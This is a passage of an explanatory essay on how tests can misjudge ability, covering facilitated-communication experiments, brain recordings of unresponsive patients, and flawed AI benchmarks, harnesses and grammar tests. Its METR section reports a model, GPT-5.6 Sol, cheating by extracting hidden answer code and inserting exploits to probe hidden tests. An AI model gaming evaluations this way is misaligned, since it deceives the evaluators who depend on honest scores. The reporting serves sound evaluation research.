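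When the pictures differed, the only pictures named correctly were those the helper had seen. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website critical of the method, judges who didn't know the technique reviewed 180 trials and found no clear correct answer to a picture that only the typist had seen. The helpers had firmly believed in the method, and the researchers had expected to confirm that it worked.

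Showing the typist and the helper different pictures was a better test than just hiding the typist's picture from the helper. If the helper sees nothing and the typing is wrong, a defender can say that the typist was nervous or couldn't find the word. That excuse doesn't work if the typist sees a key, the helper sees a cup, and the typing reads "cup", because the test has then produced the correct word for a picture that only the helper saw. The misleading hint in the Larch example works the same way.

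Simpson and Myles describe a similar test with headphones. The subject was a 29-year-old woman in Australia whom the authorities had twice removed from her home after typed messages accused her family of abuse. Her usual helper assisted her in typing answers to 40 questions she was supposed to be able to answer, divided among four conditions. When both heard the questions aloud, eight or nine of ten typed answers were right. When both heard the same questions through headphones, four were right. When they heard different questions, none of the typed answers were right for her questions and four were right for the helper's. When the helper heard only music, every answer was wrong.

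The condition with the same questions through headphones shows that the equipment itself reduced accuracy somewhat. Without that condition, a defender could have blamed the headphones for all the failures. The fair comparison is therefore between four correct answers when the helper heard her questions and none when the helper didn't.

Biklen, who defended facilitated communication, argued that objective tests would break the trust between typist and helper by implying that the typist was incompetent. A loss of trust could explain silence or random letters, but not correct answers to questions that only the helper had heard. Others might say that the typists needed more practice. Eberlin and colleagues gave 21 people 20 hours of training, according to another summary that SUNY Cortland reprints. Some helpers reported new abilities during the sessions, but none of the 21 showed unexpected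 literacy when the helper couldn't see or hear the questions.

*Controlled Studies*, a list kept by critics of supported typing, covers experiments from 1992 to 2014. Nearly all found no independent communication. A few recorded possible successes, such as two of seven participants in a 1994 study. When the researchers retested one of the seven, a student, the typing produced no message that they could confirm as the student's own. The same student communicated with perfect accuracy by exchanging pictures, so the typing had failed for some reason other than a general inability to communicate.

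Helpers can write the messages themselves without noticing. The list also describes experiments by Wegner and colleagues (2003), who asked university students to answer easy questions at random. The students answered correctly more often than chance and were only partly aware of it. In another experiment, students had to sense a partner's muscle movements and answer questions for that person. The partner was working with the researchers and had not heard the questions. The students still got many of the easy questions right, and they believed that the partner had influenced their answers considerably.

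A more recent study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text written with physical facilitation* (2023), found traces of both the user's and the helper's style in the texts, which challenges the view that the helper is the only author. However, a person's habits can affect a text's style without that person having chosen its message, and the researchers accept that their method cannot show who supplied the content. The experiments with different pictures and questions did test this.

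### Patients who follow commands without moving

Some patients with severe brain injuries have an intact mind in a body they can't control. They make no visible response when a doctor asks them to move a hand or look at something, but their brain activity changes as if they were following the instructions. Doctors call this cognitive motor dissociation.

In 2024, Bodien and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in brain recordings. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow, or electroencephalography, which measures electrical activity through the scalp, or both.

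In a typical test of this kind, a voice tells the patient to imagine playing tennis and then to rest, several times over. Researchers check whether brain activity differs between imagining and rest. The patient has to do the imagining without help, whereas helpers guided the responses in facilitated communication.

The design still has to rule out other ways of passing. Hearing a voice changes brain activity in anyone who can hear, so the task and rest periods both begin with speech. The word "tennis" might also set off a brief automatic reaction, so the researchers look for activity that lasts well after the word and stops when they tell the patient to rest. They repeat the instructions to make it less likely that random changes in brain activity will follow the same pattern. They also have to decide in advance what will count as a response, because if they searched through many brain regions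 and time windows, they could find a "response" in almost anyone.

Some false positives will remain. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of patients who aren't following commands. If none of the 241 patients were following commands, about 12 would pass by chance, or about 24 if everyone took two independent tests and needed to pass only one. Sixty passed, well above either number, so at that error rate chance could not account for all of them, though it could account for some.

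The researchers also tested 112 patients who did respond to commands at the bedside, and only 43 (38%) responded in the brain recordings. The recordings therefore missed the ability in most of the people known to have it. Failing the test is weak evidence that a silent patient cannot follow commands, and the true share who can may be higher than 25%.

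## Failures caused by the test: puzzles, code and mathematics

Like the brain recordings, benchmarks can miss real abilities. In 2025 and 2026, researchers re-examined three well-known tests on which language models had seemed to reach a limit, and found that each test had caused some of the failures.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder one step at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of n discs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

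To free the largest disc, the player first moves the n − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, and later moves them all again to put them back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes

$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

moves. That makes 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The method stays the same throughout, and only the amount of work grows.

The models had to write out the full list of moves within 64,000 tokens, and a program replayed and checked each move. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had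 not developed general problem-solving abilities. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* presented the result as further evidence that language models don't reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His clearest objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so at most five pairs can cross with a boat for three. Apple's test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that size, and a model that correctly called them impossible still scored zero on them.

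Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles. They replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. So the objection was right, but it didn't explain most of the failures.

Lawsen's point about output limits has a similar weakness. He estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so fifteen discs would need roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. A failure there would not be evidence about the model's ability. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than twelve discs. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens.

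Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models decided to stop early. Someone who repeated the experiment had seen a model write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain lists that are too short, but not lists with mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with eight discs typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes another Hanoi experiment, in which the 30,000-token limit never cut off an answer. The paper concludes that the limit wasn't the main cause of failure.

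Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for fifteen discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. Shojaee and colleagues object that the standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare a model using such tools to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand.

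The program changes what the test measures, because a computer now makes the 32,767 moves. Success shows that the model can supply the method, perhaps from memory, but not that the model can follow the method itself. To check whether the model memorised the program, a researcher could change the rules so that the standard program no longer works. A model that had only memorised the program would probably still write it.

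### Finding a plan and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same number of discs. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should take much less work than discovering one, but it's unsurprising if the models already knew the method.

To test that explanation, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Supplying the method didn't help there either. This shows that trouble carrying out a plan is enough to cause the failures, but it doesn't show whether the models could have found the plan. Lawsen's programs suggest the models could at least produce the plan for the Tower of Hanoi.

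A small error rate per move can make a model seem to lose an ability suddenly. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T moves right with probability $p^T$. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Apple tested, solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to p of about 99.3%. With the same p, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. In 25 attempts, it would average less than one success with nine discs and almost certainly have none with ten. Its score would fall to about zero even though it was no worse at making a single move.

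This calculation doesn't fit all of Apple's results. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move regardless of the number of discs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 also failed when it always used the most probable token, so random token selection isn't the main cause.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which kept the puzzle at ten discs and asked only for the first c moves. The prompt also explained how to choose the disc for each move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves disc 3. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the number of discs can't explain this because it never changed. The results fit a mathematical model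 in which small random errors add up. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning, though other explanations might fit the curve as well.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper, tests execution without planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs keys with values. At each turn it receives some keys and has to look up their values and add them to a running total. It needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from execution.

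*LEAD* (2026) breaks execution down further. Its prompts for Hanoi and Checker Jumping include the best strategy, and the model has to write each move and the resulting position. A researcher can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the position. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If it does this reliably but fails when it writes the whole list of moves, it can apply the strategy but has trouble with the length of the list.

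The question still applies to newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to stronger models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of, and attributes this to errors that compound with each extra disc.

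A model that fails the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs may well know how to solve the puzzle, and in that sense it is smarter than its score. It still can't reliably carry out a thousand simple steps, which is a limitation if the job requires them. The Hanoi experiments also don't show that the models have a hidden ability to solve River Crossing with three pairs, which they failed even though the solution is short.

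### Working code that failed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code passes automated tests that are hidden from it.

OpenAI published this set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

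In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, programmers had repaired three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had various other flaws.

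The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If no honest repair could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their scores might have had little room left to rise.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems in the audit, and OpenAI chose ones that a model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The 16% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. A model that failed a faulty test may still not have solved the problem. To find out how much faulty tests lowered a model's score, someone would have to check how much of its rejected code worked.

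A more basic flaw in auditing only the failures is that it can only raise scores. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 problems, and one in ten passes and one in ten failures are graded incorrectly. Seven passes should be failures and three failures should be passes, so the correct score is 66. An auditor who checks only the failures finds the three mistakes there and raises the score to 73, which is further from the correct score than the original 70.

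If s is the original score, f the share of passes that are wrong and g the share of failures that are wrong, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = s(1-f) + (1-s)g$$

Checking a model's failures can reveal correct answers that the test rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. For strong models, wrongly accepted answers matter more, because most of their results are passes. If a model scores 80%, grading errors in 5% of its passes raise the score by 4 percentage points, which is as much as grading errors in 20% of its failures lower it.

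OpenAI found suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The model seems to have passed because it had memorized some of the project's later history.

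OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem to see whether they had seen it in training. GPT-5 had the official fix and could have revealed it in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix when given only the problem's ID, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have leaked them.

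Faulty tests had lowered the scores and contamination had raised them. The audit does not show which effect was larger for any given model. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

### Mistakes in difficult mathematics problems

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares that answer with the answer key. Expert mathematicians checked each problem, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction.

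In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the final totals as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Unless Epoch AI had become much stricter about what counts as an error, the earlier experts had missed most of these errors.

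Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. Removing the 12 bad problems could raise a score only slightly. A model with 150 correct answers out of 350 would go from 42.9% to 44.4% if it had failed all 12. Any larger increase had to come mainly from the corrected problems. The old scores were therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the models could do, though they ranked the models fairly well.

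A smaller correction in January 2026 shows that the remedy depends on the kind of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes mistakes in two of the hardest problems. The marking software for one was wrong, so Epoch AI could re-mark the stored answers. The other problem was itself wrong, so models had to try a corrected version. Epoch AI gave this version only to models that had scored over 10%. That saved effort, and weaker models would probably have failed anyway, but it meant that only the stronger models could gain from the corrected problem.

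### How to mark answers again

Marking answers again requires a reliable judge, and automatic judges can be less competent than the models they mark. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Omni-Judge (the benchmark's original judge) and GPT-5 mini, mark the same answers to 4,181 olympiad problems. Changing the judge changed the ranking of the five tested models and moved Gemini 3 Pro to first place.

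Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. Leaving aside problems with errors of their own, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. For one problem, the key gave

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\,2i-1)$$

and GPT-5 gave $\lceil n(n+1)/3 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the shorter formula also gives 4. The two agree for every n, but Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong because the expressions looked different.

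Checking only the answers on which the two judges disagree misses cases where both make the same mistake. Ballon and colleagues had set aside 247 problems that this kind of marking could not handle, some of which referred to a missing figure. When GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the figure to work out a perimeter, Omni-Judge marked it wrong, and GPT-5 mini also did not mark such replies as correct.

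The person who decides the right answer should do so before seeing the model's answer. A fluent but wrong solution can persuade a tired marker that the key is mistaken, just as von Osten's expectations affected his experiments with Clever Hans. The mathematicians in this study checked GPT-5's answers with help from a panel of language models that included GPT-5 itself. This hardly matters for the formula above, because anyone can check the proof, but it would matter more where the panel's opinion was the main evidence. Disagreement with the key is weak evidence of an error by itself. Berriche and colleagues found that most of the errors they suspected were false alarms.

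Markers should also check a random sample of the passes, and apply the same corrections to every model. One problem in the olympiad set was to find the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem from a particular November 2023 competition. Nobody could work that out without the competition papers. GPT-5 answered correctly and got the mark, so an auditor who checked only its failures would have missed the flawed problem.

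## One model with several scores: ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon

A model can get two very different scores even when the questions and marking are sound, because testers can surround it with different software. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games, provides a well-documented example.

### Games without instructions

On each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, written as text, and picks an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The model isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing, and it needs what it learns on the early levels to complete the later ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that made the benchmark, had ten members of the public try each game. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it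 without having seen it before.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Beyond that, the official test ends the attempt and the level counts as zero. Later levels carry more weight. A total of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean a model finished 62.7% of the games.

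When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In early September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, which got 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

### What the second harness keeps

The lower score comes from what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness. After each turn, this harness adds the grid and the model's visible reply to a record that the model sees on the next turn, but discards the model's private reasoning. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest turns. ARC Prize tells the model in the prompt that its reply will carry over, so the model can keep a fact by writing it in a reply and copying it into later ones.

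Suppose a model works out on turn 5 that a yellow bar shows its remaining fuel, but replies only "press left". On turn 6 it can see that it pressed left, but it has to work out again what the bar means. By turn 500, it may also no longer be able to see the turns that showed what the bar does.

The Provider Adapter harness changes both steps, using features the model's provider designed. It sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it replaces old turns with a summary instead of dropping them, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Neither change gives the model outside information about the games.

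ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra's scores at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

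The two headline scores come from different rows. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, but one run per setting isn't enough to establish that.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI announced that Astra had topped the benchmark with 99.9%, and people compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison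 is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI.

### Whether the software reveals ability or adds it

OpenAI had already argued in July that the Standard harness understated what its models could do. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that its models are trained with access to their earlier reasoning and that its products run them the same way. On this argument, the Standard harness prevents models from using an ability, much as a tight limit on answer length does. The human players could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, which seems relevant.

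François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, partly agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them clearly. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

The opposing argument is that deciding what to remember is part of playing a long game. The Standard harness leaves those decisions to the model, while the adapter makes some of them automatically. TNW concludes that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system. Harding and Sharadin's fixed-point rule would treat both harnesses as background conditions, but it doesn't determine how much a particular harness contributed.

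Some harnesses clearly supply the ability. ARC Prize released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a handcrafted harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The person who designed the harness probably deserves much of the credit for the high score, since the same strategy didn't work on the second game.

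### The same software on weaker models

A researcher can test how much a harness contributes to Astra's score by putting weaker models in it. If the harness accounts for most of the score, the weaker models should score nearly as high as Astra. Ideally, she would run every model in both harnesses, on the same games and with the same limit on actions.

In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's ARC-AGI-3 score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same two features took Astra, a stronger model, to almost 100%. OpenAI ran its test itself, on the 25 public games, whereas Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize now considers the public games harder, which may explain part of the gap. But it accepts outside submissions only if their scores on the two sets differ by at most 15 points, so the choice of games probably doesn't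 explain a difference of about 60 points.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) provides a second comparison, using a harness that keeps a complete log of the game and lets the model search it with programs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% in this harness and GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%. Both had scored about 0.5% or less in ARC Prize's own tests (for GPT-5.5, see *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, reached 97.4%, though this was the better of two runs with a full allowance of actions. The harness greatly improved the scores of the weaker models, but the choice of model still mattered a great deal. ARC Prize also ran Astra in this harness and describes the outcome as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

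Other results are harder to use. NVIDIA reports 100% on the public games for Claude Opus 5 inside a system with lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for the same model. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't isolate its system's contribution, since the reasoning setting and much else also differed. ARC Prize listed several smaller models below 6% in October and November 2026 but didn't name the harness for each score, so these figures can't serve as the control either.

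Even a perfect version of this control would leave part of the question open. Sol's low score shows that the adapter can't play the games by itself, but the adapter could still have contributed to Astra's score by providing help that Sol couldn't use.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tests parts of a harness separately to find out what they contribute. It first uses invented tasks in which a model sees a fact early and needs it much later to choose among ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was right in 15, about as often as by guessing. But when it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. The shorter history had removed information the model needed without making the model less capable.

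Lencevicius then invited the model to carry notes forward, as the Standard harness does, and success rose to only 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and the model answered correctly in all of those episodes. The Standard harness therefore exposes a real weakness in the model, which seldom wrote a good note even though it could use one.

He also broke down the gap on ARC-AGI-3, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The two harnesses' scores differed by 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of the gap without returning the model's private reasoning. Summaries without the invitation closed only 43%, and returning the reasoning closed the rest. Notes and saved reasoning therefore seem to have much the same effect. The percentages are rough because they come from one run per game and configuration.

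The adapter probably supplies memory while Astra plays the games. The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games when its earlier reasoning stays available. The 62.7% score is the better guide to how it would perform in a job where it must choose what to write down.

Changing the harness often matters much less. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested two models on 80 programming tasks, running each model in its vendor's harness and in a neutral one, and found neither type of harness clearly better on average. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in its vendor's harness on repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on contest problems. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three harnesses produced the same ranking of three models on 36 AI research tasks. Memory may explain why the harness mattered so much more in the games. In programming tasks, the files remain available,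 so a model that has lost its earlier reasoning can reread them, like the model in Lencevicius's experiment that could look the fact up.

### Three values from the same runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes, it isn't the time for which the model itself can keep working. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on many tasks. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$ is

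$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

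| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

One set of runs can lead to such different estimates depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model gets ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester discards those runs, and 90% if cheating counts as success.

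METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task it may never have tried honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve, discarding those runs also makes it look more capable than it is. The same problem arises when a researcher discards outputs that don't look like attempts.

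The test also has too few long tasks to measure a long horizon precisely. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so the two larger values depend on extending the curve well beyond most of the data. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

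METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A more direct check would be to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. If Sol then solved them, the 11.3-hour estimate would have been too low.

### Papers that test one model and describe AI

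These comparisons depend on knowing which model someone tested and how. Academic papers often leave this out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates they found, 18,574 met their criteria for counting as a model evaluation.

Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the tested models and the best one publicly available at the time was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested and best available models grew by about 4 points a year.

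But most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. An estimated date that is too late makes the gap look too large, because better models have come out in the meantime. But researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to test recent models. The evidence that papers lag behind the best models seems strong, but the size of the lag is much less certain.

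Papers also rarely report elicitation details. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the test used a small, cheap model with reasoning off.

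Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model or better settings. They give an example of how weak choices might add up, in which a system keeps only about 12% of the best available performance. Several steps in that example change the model as well as the settings, as they acknowledge, so the 12% figure doesn't reflect elicitation alone.

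If a paper tests an old model and a newer one does better, the old model's score may still have been accurate. The mistake is to apply that score to AI as a whole. Only another test of the old model, for example with its reasoning switched on, could show that it was smarter than its score.

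## Grammar tests: asking a model against reading its probabilities

In 2023 and 2024, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published opposite findings about the same two language models. One team asked the models whether English sentences were grammatical, and the answers were barely better than guesses. Another team compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and by that measure the models knew the grammar very well. Both models are long out of date, but the question of which measure to believe is still relevant.

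### A bias towards yes

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 on 80 sentences. The sentences covered eight points of English grammar, and half were grammatical. One of the harder ungrammatical sentences begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ends "was stolen later". It lacks a verb, such as "won", to say what the athlete did. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

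Only 57.2% of the three models' answers were right, on a test where always answering "yes" scores 50%. The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time overall, and Davinci3 did so 89.1% of the time. On the ungrammatical sentences, none of the models did better than chance, and the 80 people who judged the same sentences did far better than the models.

The errors made some difference to the models' answers. The two totals in Dentella and colleagues' paper imply that the models said yes to about 82% of the grammatical sentences and 68% of the ungrammatical ones. The paper's conclusion that the models were insensitive to the errors is therefore slightly too strong.

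The models also contradicted themselves. On average, about 1.8 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer. The researchers argued that tiredness or distraction can explain people's slips but not a model's. But sampling alone can produce contradictions, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will output "no" in about two of ten draws. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) makes this point about temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are.

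### The same models on pairs of sentences

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of the 80 sentences with one that differs only in the grammatical feature being tested. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Researchers calculate the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It processes the two sentences separately and is not asked a question.

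Davinci2 and davinci3 got all or nearly all the pairs right, except in centre embedding, the construction in the trophy sentence. People had trouble with it too, and judged only 47.1% of those sentences correctly. The more a sentence's probability exceeded its partner's, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude for both models.

Some of the supposed human errors were probably differences of dialect or taste. For example, 43% of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

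Hu and colleagues also noticed that the people had chosen between two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they repeated the question with the instruction that the people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were now more accurate than people. But davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, so the difference in format doesn't explain their failure. Davinci3's answers didn't distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although it almost always gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

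### The critics' reply

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that people and models had been held to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, while models got credit for ranking two sentences correctly. More than half of the sentences in the new test had not appeared in the earlier one, and nobody had tested people on the pairs.

The critics argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found sorted 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as well as the models had done when asked. These figures are generous because the critics chose each cut-off using the same sentences it was tested on.

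They also found a marking error. A model was supposed to reply C for "correct" or N for "not correct", but it wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which was counted as a C. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but it weakens the claim that models beat people when asked.

### Why a cut-off fails

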